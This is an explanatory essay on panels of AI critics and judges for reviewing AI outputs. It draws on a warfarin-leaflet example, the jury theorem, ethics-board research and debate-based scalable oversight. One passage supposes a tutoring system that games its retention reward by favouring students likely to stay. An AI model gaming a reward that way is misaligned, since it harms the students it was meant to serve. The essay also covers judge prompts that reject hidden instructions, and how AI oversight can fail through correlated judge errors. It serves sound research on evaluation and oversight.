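# Panels of critics with different roles as a way to review AI outputs

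## What a panel of critics is and why one might be used

A panel of critics is a group of reviewers who examine the same output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, together with a rule for combining their findings into one result. The output may be an answer to a question, a summary, a computer program or a letter to a patient. A critic is a person or AI model that examines an output and reports faults or a score. A judge is a person or AI model that gives a verdict on an output, with or without hearing from critics first. These panels borrow from older institutions. Some resemble an ethics board, whose members speak for different groups, and others resemble a court, where two parties argue opposite cases before someone neutral.

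Developers compare AI models by scoring their answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. They can also use scores as rewards during training, adjusting the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A company or hospital may also check an output before releasing it or acting on it. Human reviewers are slow and expensive and often disagree with one another, so developers now give much of this work to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system that reads and writes text (You, Cai and colleagues, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026).

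In medicine, AI checks on outputs before use are still rare. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies of AI judges. In 37 of them the judge scored or compared outputs for evaluation only, in nine it was part of a system of several AI agents, and in three it supplied the reward for training. One study had reached production, so most of what researchers know about AI review of medical text comes from test conditions.

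### How a language model acts as a judge

A language model needs little more than a written instruction, or prompt, to act as a judge. The prompt states the task and the criteria, contains the output under review, and specifies the form of the reply. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output, C is everything else in the prompt (the original question, the criteria, and perhaps a reference answer or some worked examples), and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can base its verdict only on x, C, and what it learned in training.

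*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for the common judging formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response, writes out its reasoning, and then rates the response, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses and picks the better one. Reference-guided scoring adds a correct answer to the prompt, which helps on factual matters where the judge's knowledge may be poor. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, adds the checklist, which breaks a broad assessment into many narrow questions. Prompts for training can be terser. The pointwise template in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires the judge to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 9, and it includes rules against outputs that contain hidden instructions to the judge.

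A single judge can do well on some tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten models with prompts that ranged from a couple of sentences to several pages of principles, steps and examples. When the judges rated the sentiment or toxicity of a sentence, their average scores differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. When they marked answers to very hard exam questions right or wrong, they were 96.5% accurate on average.

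Two details of the second test limit how far its results apply to a new document. The judges were given the correct answers, which nobody has for a new document. And for 553 of the 600 items, the "true" label was whatever at least 90% of the judge designs had agreed on, so a mistake common to nearly all of them would have counted as correct. The choice of model also mattered much more than the average suggests. Some judges erred mostly by passing wrong answers and others mostly by failing right ones, and changing the model could shift the share of lenient errors by as much as 56 percentage points. Layout also has an effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges given a list of score descriptions tend to favour those at particular positions in the list.

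### A running example: the warfarin leaflet

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write a leaflet for each patient who starts taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, based on the patient's medical record. Mistakes matter because too much warfarin can cause serious bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of clots. Before a leaflet goes out, a clinician, a patient, and a privacy officer review it.

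Suppose a draft tells a patient taking warfarin that ibuprofen is fine for a headache. The clinician catches this at once, because ibuprofen raises the chance of bleeding, and *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), rules it out unless a doctor has agreed. The draft also covers missed doses. The NHS's *How and when to take warfarin* tells patients to take a missed dose if they remember it the same day, to skip it if they remember the next day, and never to take two doses at once. The draft gives this rule correctly but packs it into one long sentence about dosing intervals, which the patient struggles to follow even though the clinician reads it easily.

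Two reviewers disagree about how to fix the last fault. The record shows that the patient takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression that people on warfarin should avoid. The draft's front page, which any visitor to the house may see, says this and mentions the patient's depression. The clinician wants to keep the warning prominent, while the privacy officer wants the diagnosis removed. A general warning that doesn't mention depression might satisfy both, but some patients skim past general warnings.

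Actual reviews of such texts tend to use fewer kinds of reviewer. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) had two clinical pharmacists rate chatbot answers to eleven common questions about warfarin and four other blood thinners, without knowing the source of each answer. Answers from every source averaged above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, clarity and completeness. No patients took part, although "clarity" meant clarity to a patient, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that expert ratings may miss what patients understand. They also warn that public chatbots were never meant to protect the medical history people type into them, a risk that a pharmacist rating the text for accuracy would have no reason to raise.

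The choice of criterion can decide which text is judged better. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* (2025), by Erkan, Rahman and colleagues, four surgeons rated two chatbots' answers to forty patients' questions. ChatGPT scored higher for scientific adequacy (4.38 against 4.17) and Gemini for clarity (4.69 against 4.48). According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, answers rated higher for empathy sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

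### Four ways in which critics can differ

The clinician, the patient and the privacy officer each have a stakeholder role, meaning that each reviews on behalf of a different affected group. An AI critic gets such a role from a persona, a written description of whom to play. Yu describes MAJ-EVAL, a system that writes personas based on documents in the relevant field and then has groups of simulated doctors, patients and caregivers discuss a medical summary.

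Critics can also differ in the side they argue. The hospital might instruct one critic to argue that the leaflet is unsafe and another to defend it, regardless of what either would conclude on its own. In the AI literature, "debate" means that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. CourtEval, another system in Yu's review, uses a similar procedure. A grader proposes a score, a critic attacks the output, a defender answers, and the grader then revises the score. A side differs from an interest, since a critic told to attack the leaflet may raise bleeding, reading level and privacy together, while a clinician with no side to argue may approve it.

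Critics can also differ in the information they hold. The clinician may have the patient's blood results, and the privacy officer may know which outside company runs the language model. With AI critics, the designer decides what information each one gets. One critic can receive the medical record while another sees only the leaflet, or one can have access to a database of medicines. You and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a judge may be unable to tell from the text alone whether a stated dose matches current prescribing information, but a judge that can search may easily find out.

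Finally, critics can run on different models, drawn from one model family or several. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design or training lineage. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared single judges with groups of three judges that ran on different models but had the same prompt and scale. The groups reduced average bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Groups that used one model and varied only the level of detail in the prompt did less well.

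Among people, these differences mostly occur together. A patient on a committee brings a patient's interest and knowledge, and a mind of their own. A designer of AI critics can vary one without the others, for example by giving one model three personas and the same leaflet to read each time. That panel nominally has three interests, but it has only one body of information and one underlying model. The definition used by You and colleagues does not count this as a distinct kind of evaluation if the personas merely repeat the same overall scoring task under new names. It depends more on what the critic has to check, and what it has to check it with, than on what the critic is called.

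### Two reasons for having a panel

People want panels for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is to catch more errors, and the other is to give the people affected by an output some say in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes a corresponding distinction for group decisions in general, between epistemic views, which concern whether the group gets the answer right by some outside standard, and procedural views, which concern whether it respects people's right to take part.

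Catching errors and giving patients a say are separate goals, and a panel can achieve one without the other. Three models from different developers, all instructed to look for medical errors, may well find the ibuprofen mistake, but they give patients no say. A committee of patients with real power over the wording does give them a say, but it may miss the mistake. An AI critic in the role of a patient may be good at spotting sentences that patients find hard, which would help catch errors. But it doesn't give patients a say, so a hospital would be wrong to claim on this basis that it had consulted its patients.

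Medicines law already involves patients in reviewing leaflets. Under *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets*, from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), a company must show that its leaflet reflects consultation with the patients it is meant for. The European Union's directive on medicines, under the title *Labelling and Package Leaflet*, says this consultation is meant to ensure that the leaflet is "legible, clear and easy to use". Patients are consulted here to catch errors. Patients who wanted to decide whether a leaflet should mention depression at all would be asking for more than that.

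### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument that several judges catch more errors than one is a theorem which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It rests on these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct however the group votes.
- Every judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
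- The judges are right or wrong independently of one another.
- The majority decides.

Given all this, the probability that the majority is right rises as the panel grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

Suppose each judge on a panel is independently right 70% of the time about whether a leaflet contains a dangerous error. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, for a total of 0.784. For n judges who are each right with probability p, the probability that a majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, this probability is about 90%.

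| Number of judges | Each 70% accurate, independent | Each 40% accurate, independent | Each 70% accurate, all wrong on the same fifth of leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 80% |

The 40% column shows why p has to exceed one half. When judges are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes their vote less accurate.

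How much a panel improves on a single judge depends on how independent its judges are. In the last column, they are not fully independent, because one fifth of the leaflets contain an error that no judge recognises. On the rest, each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%. A panel of nine such judges reaches 80%, and a panel of nine hundred would do no better. Errors of this kind are called correlated errors, because they fall on the same items more often than the errors of independent critics with the same accuracy would. The loss can be expressed as the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent critics that would carry as much information as the actual panel. For the nine judges in the last column, it is between three and five.

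The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that judges who never confer may still not be independent. They may rely on the same misleading evidence or have learnt the same way of looking at a problem, and so make the same mistakes. For AI judges, training is an obvious common cause of such mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that a judge from the same family as the model that wrote a clinical text is likely to have the same gaps in its knowledge, and so to give high marks to the errors that the family tends to miss. How much the errors of any particular critics overlap has to be measured.

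The theorem also assumes that all the judges are answering the same question, but the three reviewers of the warfarin leaflet are answering different ones. Only the clinician notices the problem with ibuprofen, and only the patient is confused by the advice on missed doses, so a majority vote would dismiss each complaint by two to one. Such a panel covers more kinds of fault, but it needs a different aggregation rule (the rule that turns several verdicts into one), such as a veto for each reviewer. Some disputes may also have no correct answer for a vote to find. There is a correct answer to whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but whether a front page may mention depression to strengthen a warning depends partly on what the patient would accept.

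### Four positions

There are four main ways to arrange the review. The first gives critics stakeholder roles, so that each group the output could harm has a critic considering its interests. The second appoints advocates for and against the output, in the belief that a neutral judge will decide better after hearing the strongest case for each side. The third puts the same question to different models, since extra critics add little if they all make the same mistakes. The fourth relies on one strong reviewer backed by people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which AI judges handle routine assessment and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to human experts.

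## The case for stakeholder roles, and the record of ethics boards

Supporters of stakeholder roles argue that what reviewers notice depends on the work they do and on what would happen to them if the output were wrong. The clinician could read the warfarin leaflet ten times without stumbling over the sentence about missed doses, because clinicians read such sentences all day. A more careful reading or a second clinician would not help much, so the leaflet needs a reader in a different position.

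Research on ethics boards offers a little evidence for this. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which healthy members of the public rated the risks of typical research higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. The study doesn't show which rating was right, but a board made up only of professionals might never have discussed the difference.

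Whether reviewers with assigned roles catch more faults than general reviewers depends on how narrow each reviewer's attention is. Suppose a leaflet contains one fault, equally likely to concern medicine, readability or privacy, and a single complaint is enough to stop it. Three general reviewers who each have a 40% chance of noticing any fault will catch it 78% of the time, if they notice independently (1 − 0.6³). Three specialists who each notice 80% of the faults in their own area and 10% of the others will catch it 84% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.9²). But if the general reviewers improve to 50%, they will catch it 88% of the time, more often than the specialists. Supporters of roles assume that general reviewers are weak outside their own field and tend to share the same weaknesses, in which case even 78% is an overestimate.

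Another argument for separate roles is that reasonable people disagree about some faults. Suppose one draft of the leaflet keeps the mention of depression on the front page and scores 9 out of 10 for safety and 4 for privacy, while another moves it inside and scores 7 and 8. If safety makes up four fifths of the overall score, the first draft wins by 8.0 to 7.2. If the two count equally, the second wins by 7.5 to 6.5. A judge that gives only a single score for "quality" applies a weighting like this without stating it, and the person who wrote the judge's prompt may never have chosen one. Critics with separate roles report both scores, so somebody has to decide openly how to weigh them. Tumilty and colleagues likewise think that a narrow membership does the most damage when a judgement depends on values, as it does in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

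Roles also make someone answerable. If a named officer signs off on privacy, a patient whose diagnosis has leaked knows whom to ask, and the officer knows in advance that they may be asked. A single general reviewer can overlook privacy without neglecting a duty. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human supervision of AI systems, recommends that organisations assign each oversight task explicitly for much the same reason. It adds a warning that applies to any scheme of roles: people who are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it create only an illusion of control.

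### The institutional review board as a design

The best-documented panel of this general kind is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule govern its membership and powers (45 CFR 46.107 to 46.109, 2020). They apply the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated so they could watch the disease progress.

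A board must have at least five members of varying backgrounds. The regulation gives two purposes for the variety, "complete and adequate review" and respect for the board's advice, which are close to the two reasons for having a panel, catching errors and giving people a say. At least one member must have mainly scientific concerns, because the board has to understand a study's methods to judge whether the study is worth its risks. At least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, as a check on what scientists take for granted. The federal definition, which St. Olaf College reproduces for its own board, classifies members by the standpoint from which their training, background and occupation would incline them to view research.

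At least one member must have no affiliation with the institution, either directly or through immediate family. The institution gains money and prestige from research, and its employees may hesitate to block a colleague's work. Boards that regularly review research on children, prisoners or others who are vulnerable to pressure must consider including someone who knows that group well, but they are not required to include one.

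The rules also bar members with a conflicting interest in a project from taking part in its review, except to give the board information, which prevents researchers from approving their own work. Outside experts may advise the board but not vote. The board must keep a list of its members that states their qualifications, their ties to the institution and their "representative capacity", so an inspector can see what each person was supposed to contribute.

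For a full review, a majority of the members must be present, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. This quorum rule stops a board from recruiting a nonscientist and then meeting without them. The regulation doesn't require the chair to attend, but a board can't proceed without its nonscientist, according to *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, a guide from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences.

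A nonscientist who attends can speak but cannot veto a study. On a board of five, three members make a quorum and two of those three can approve a study, so two scientists can outvote the only nonscientist present. That nonscientist may also be the only unaffiliated member, since the wording does not prevent one person from filling both places.

The board can approve a study, require changes to it, or refuse it. By requiring changes, it can remove a risk without losing the research. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond, which makes arbitrary refusals harder and lets the board correct its misunderstandings. Unless an exception applies, it must review approved studies at least once a year, because some risks appear only after the work has started.

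None of these rules requires a board to include someone who has taken part in research. International guidelines quoted by Tumilty and colleagues call for community members or representatives of patients' groups and, ideally, people who have been research participants. AAHRPP's *Element II.1.A*, an American accreditation standard, calls for a member who represents "the general perspective of participants". The Common Rule itself requires only a mixture of standpoints. Whether an American board works as a panel of stakeholders therefore depends largely on what its lay members do once appointed.

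### What lay members do in meetings

Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) studied this directly in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*. They observed and recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres, coded the transcripts, and interviewed 15 community members (their term for unaffiliated members) and 152 other members and staff. A board usually assigns each study to a primary reviewer, who reads it most closely, and often to one or two secondary reviewers. Community members were seldom primary reviewers and had misgivings about that role. As secondary reviewers, they contributed less than other members did.

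Community members did pay attention to different things. When they reviewed an application, they were more likely than other reviewers to raise confidentiality. When they were not assigned to review it, they played a much larger role and talked more than the reviewers did about what the consent form disclosed. These results give some support to the argument from position but less to the idea of representation, because Lidz and colleagues thought that community members mostly offered a nonscientific view of the study and its consent form, more than they represented the community.

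The members themselves tend to describe the job in similar terms. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports a survey of boards at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Of the 28 nonscientists surveyed, 89% replied, and nearly three quarters of those who replied thought their primary duty was to review the consent form. In a 1986 survey that Tumilty and colleagues cite, lay members ranked representing participants fairly low among their responsibilities. In a British study, some members couldn't say clearly whether they counted as lay or expert.

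Part of the problem is that boards recruit lay members unsystematically and tell them little about their role. Some lay members are retired doctors or scientists. Others see themselves mainly as people without expertise and rely on the scientists for everything except the consent form. Tumilty and colleagues contrast them with members of community advisory boards, separate bodies that advise researchers on behalf of a community. In one comparison, those members saw themselves as experts on their community and its experiences, while the nonscientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise. Giving someone a label such as "lay member" or "patient representative" may help little unless they also get a definite task.

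Most of the scientists are quiet too. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues examined meetings at eight of the 25 academic medical centres that receive the most money from the National Institutes of Health. Primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to the discussion of each study, while other members contributed little. The researchers suggest that smaller boards might do the work equally well. A supporter of roles could reply that a silent member may still deter the others from proposing something indefensible, though a recording can't show this. A panel's designer can more usefully infer that someone with a role but no assigned reading will probably say little about most cases.

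### What boards check, and how far they disagree

The boards' attention is uneven even on matters that the regulations tell them to consider. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises another study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, and 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways of reducing it. Some reviewers may have settled these points on paper beforehand, so their absence from a meeting doesn't prove that the panel neglected them. Still, the panels had a broad mandate and spent much of their effort on the consent form, the one document that every member could read and mark up.

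Another way to test ethics boards is to compare how they handle the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an observational study that needed approval at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed it to qualify for expedited review, in which one or a few experienced members decide without a full meeting. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it although it didn't qualify, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form, and only 12% asked for changes to procedure or substance.

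*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a similar experience with nine sites, which exchanged more than 15,000 pages of material without substantially changing the study's essential procedures. It concludes that this had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. But no participant was harmed, and in a minimal-risk study the boards may have had no harm to prevent.

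In *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, Marjorie Speers, who headed the association that accredits American review programmes, separates the unnecessary part of this disagreement, which arises because boards don't know the regulations or how to use them, from the part that is necessary. For example, a clinic whose patients mostly speak Spanish should ask for a different consent form. Two towns may also differ in how they feel about researchers reading medical records, and the Common Rule expects boards to be sensitive to community attitudes.

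One needs a standard outside the boards to tell which kind of variation occurred, and Green and colleagues had one for a few of their cases. The site that exempted the study broke the regulations. Twelve sites asked for, and two insisted on, provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, which is an error because the boards exist to protect participants. The single refusal is harder to classify. That board may have misread the study, or it may have set a lower limit on acceptable risk, as a board is entitled to do. The same ambiguity would arise if a hospital's privacy critic and clinical critic disagreed about the warfarin leaflet, and counting their disagreements would not resolve it.

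Nobody has measured whether the boards prevent harm. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies covered the boards' structure, procedures and decisions and showed much variation and some inefficiency, but none evaluated how effective the boards were. Fourteen years later, Tumilty and colleagues still found few studies of how membership affects decisions, and none on the effect of including participants' perspectives. Abdirisak, in *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, remarks that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to research.

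The gap has practical causes. The law requires review, so there is no comparable group of studies without it. When a board refuses a study, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. Serious harm is also rare. Suppose that one study in a thousand would cause a serious avoidable injury without review, and that review halves this rate. A trial with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level) would need about 47,000 studies with review and another 47,000 without. The weak evidence is therefore consistent with ethics boards working well or hardly at all.

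### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Review boards rarely deal with the wider effects of AI research. Much of this research involves no human subjects, and under federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up a separate panel to review these effects, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel after its first year. The panel has leverage because researchers who win a grant from a large AI programme at the university cannot receive the money until they complete the review.

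Applicants write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and what they will do about those risks. Two panel members then read each proposal, one from roughly the same field as the project and one who brings a complementary view. The panel that year included anthropologists, historians, philosophers and doctors as well as computer scientists. Each reader writes comments and rates their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that cause the most concern, and may ask the researchers to respond or change their plans. It can recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

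In one of the larger projects, researchers planned AI tutoring systems for schools. The panel asked whose backgrounds the training data would represent and whether the systems would become an excuse to replace teachers. It also asked whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might learn to concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway. That question combines a technical point about rewards with concern for students from poor families, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to assume that a teacher would be in the room, to test the system with diverse groups, and to consult experts in educational equity.

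In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals and eventually supported them all, after asking for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones. On 26 of the small projects, panel members raised at least one issue that the researchers hadn't. The researchers most often wrote about whether their data or participants were representative (18 projects). The panel most often raised harm to particular groups, on 11 projects, while the researchers had mentioned it on seven. In a survey with replies from 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their research design. The effect seemed more modest in interviews with 16 researchers. Four could name a specific change, including one who had reorganised the whole project around privacy, and six more expected the review to shape later work.

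These figures are encouraging for a new panel, but they support the case for roles only weakly. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The count of 26 also doesn't separate the two panel members' contributions. Two more computer scientists with the same instructions might have raised new issues on many of the same projects. Showing that the mix of disciplines made the difference would require comparing the mixed pairs with pairs of computer scientists.

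The ESR also lacked stakeholders in the full sense. Its members were all academics at one university, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation. Members were supposed to coach the researchers but tended to act like journal reviewers, and they disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection.

By late 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute that awards the grants. The review's staff classify every proposal and comment by the risks raised. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, loss of privacy in 45%, errors by the tool in 34%, and the exclusion of affected communities from the design in 26%. When the panel reviewed an AI system that might diagnose certain cancers, one of its worries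 was that insurers could use the results to refuse claims. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of the diagnoses would have had no reason to consider insurers.

### Dividing the oversight of AI among roles

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight of AI systems already in use among several roles. An operator may watch individual outputs, while a specialist in the subject reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that operators and developers are communicating. They group these tasks into layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops a single output, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

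For the warfarin leaflets, a nurse might read each one and send doubtful cases to a pharmacist. The developers would count how often the system misses a dangerous combination of medicines, and a compliance officer could order changes if the leaflets kept revealing diagnoses. Each of these people has different information and can act on what they find, which the lay member of an ethics board often can't do. The scheme fits the argument about answerability well.

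The framework does less for representation. Its four roles are based on the work that needs doing, and none belongs to a patient. Patients might appear in the compliance layer, where Gaube and colleagues imagine a hospital officer using patients' reports to order that a model be retrained, but they would only supply evidence for the officer's decision. The framework is also a proposal from a 2025 seminar and has not yet been tested in a trial. Gaube and colleagues do say that such a scheme should be judged by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and research on ethics boards lacks this measurement.

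### Where the comparison with AI critics strains

An ethics board reviews plans, and it works slowly. The ESR handled a little over thirty proposals a year. A hospital may produce that many leaflets in a morning, and no committee could meet about each one. A board could more plausibly review the system that writes the leaflets, including its instructions, the records it may read and the front-page template, and leave the individual leaflets to faster critics. This would suit the dispute about depression, a policy question that would otherwise come up again with every patient who takes an antidepressant remedy, but it would not catch a mistake in a single text, such as the ibuprofen error.

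Board members also bring experience from outside the meeting. A patient who takes warfarin knows what it is like to look for the leaflet at night after missing a dose, and will bear the consequences if the advice is bad. An AI critic given a patient's persona can draw only on its training and its prompt, and experiments are needed to test whether the persona changes what the model finds.

The rules on independence don't carry over easily either. An unaffiliated member can refuse to go along with the institution, resign, and tell a newspaper why, but the hospital or its supplier writes an AI critic's role and can rewrite it if the critic's objections become expensive. A rule like the one on conflicts of interest would at least stop a model from voting on its own output. Only a person can answer to a patient for a leak, so a hospital with an AI privacy critic would still need a privacy officer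 responsible for what the critic lets through.

One advantage of AI critics is that researchers can test them in ways that no ethics board would allow. A hospital could take a thousand draft leaflets, plant a known fault in half of them, and have the panel review them all with and without its patient critic. It could then replace the patient critic with a second general reviewer and repeat the test on the same leaflets. Nobody has made this last comparison for the lay member of an ethics board.

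## The case for opposed advocates before a neutral judge

Courts also divide review among several people, but by side. In an adversarial trial, as in England or the United States, each party looks for evidence that helps its own case and attacks the other party's case, and a judge or jury with no stake in the result decides. In an inquisitorial trial, as in France or Germany, the judge directs much of the inquiry. A hospital could review its warfarin leaflets in either style, with an attacker and a defender before a neutral judge or with one neutral critic.

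Supporters of the adversarial style expect an advocate who gains by finding a fault to search harder than a neutral inquirer. They also expect the judge's job to be easier, because comparing two arguments takes less knowledge than building either. A judge who has never heard that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin can still see that the attacker has quoted the NHS and that the defender has no answer.

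### Why an advocate might search harder

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises a 1986 model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which interested parties already have evidence that they can hide but not forge. A sophisticated decision-maker understands what each party wants and draws conclusions from silence. If the company that sells the leaflet system won't show its error rates, the hospital can assume they are bad. An unsophisticated decision-maker learns only what somebody reveals, and so does better with several parties whose interests conflict, because one party often wants to reveal what another would hide.

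Usually, though, somebody has to find the evidence first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how a decision-maker can get people to look for it. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues restate it, a contract can depend only on the final decision, not on how hard people searched or what they found.

Suppose a hospital has tried its leaflet system on one ward and can now expand it, withdraw it or continue the trial. Searching patients' feedback might turn up a strong reason to expand, and searching the error logs might turn up a strong reason to withdraw. Each search costs the searcher £120 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other. If both searches succeed or both fail, the hospital continues the trial.

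The hospital could hire one investigator for both searches and pay a bonus if the decision is to expand or withdraw:

- With one search, the investigator earns the bonus 40% of the time.
- With two, exactly one of them must succeed, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time.
- The second search therefore adds only 8 percentage points, and the bonus must reach 120 ÷ 0.08 = £1,500 to make it worthwhile.
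- On average the hospital pays 0.48 × £1,500 = £720 for £240 worth of effort.

The hospital could instead hire two advocates, and pay one a bonus only if it expands the system and the other only if it withdraws the system. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of £120 ÷ 0.24 = £500 is enough to make both search, and the hospital pays £240 on average for the same work.

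The single investigator costs more because two good findings cancel out and earn the investigator no more than doing nothing would. A bonus for carrying on with the trial wouldn't help, since an investigator who did nothing would collect it too. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus for change would persuade the investigator to do the second one. Even the £1,500 works only if the investigator commits to both searches at the start. An investigator who could stop after finding a reason to expand would do so, because searching further could only lose the bonus.

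Advocates have a similar problem when searches take time. Once one has found strong evidence, the other gives up, because it can at best restore the status quo, which pays nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that having the advocates search in turn avoids this cheaply, though the decision takes longer. For example, a spending ministry argues for a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. In the hospital's case, the second advocate would get £300 for restoring the status quo if the first had succeeded, or for winning outright if the first had failed. In a later model, *Partisan Advocates*, people who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

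This argument carries over to AI critics only in part. Training can reward a model for winning an argument, but a model that is only prompted to attack a leaflet gets no such reward. Dewatripont and Tirole's problem also arises because nobody can write a contract that pays a person according to effort, but the hospital can log which records an AI critic opened and how long it worked. If one neutral AI critic searches too little, the hospital can order a second search.

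### Experiments on legal procedure

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran experiments on the two styles of trial. In one, with Allan Lind, law students played lawyers who could buy facts about a case. When the early facts went against a client, lawyers working for that client bought more than neutral investigators did, roughly as one would expect from the economic argument. But the extra facts also made weak cases look stronger to the person deciding than the full evidence would have. In another experiment, some of the people deciding first read material that led them to expect a particular verdict, and adversarial presentation weakened the effect of that expectation.

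Participants also tended to rate the adversarial procedure as fairer, whether they won or lost, apparently because it let them present their own case. Thibaut and Walker eventually recommended it for conflicts of interest, and more control by a neutral third party for disputes about facts. By that standard, an inquirer should handle the ibuprofen error, and advocates should argue over whether to mention depression on the front page. The fairness results matter for AI review only when a person has a case to present, such as a patient who has complained, because an AI critic doesn't care whether it is heard.

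Michael Block and colleagues (2000) tested whether inquisitorial and adversarial procedures revealed a damaging fact that one participant knew and had reason to hide. The inquisitorial procedure did better when the opponent knew nothing about the fact, and the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a clue to follow up. Likewise, a strong motive would help an AI attacker little if it could see only the leaflet. It would also need information such as the patient's record or a database of medicines.

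### Debate as a way to supervise AI

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

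*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debate can shrink the judge's task. One AI, the author, writes a large change to a program, and another, the reviewer, claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step to show that it works. The reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the program.

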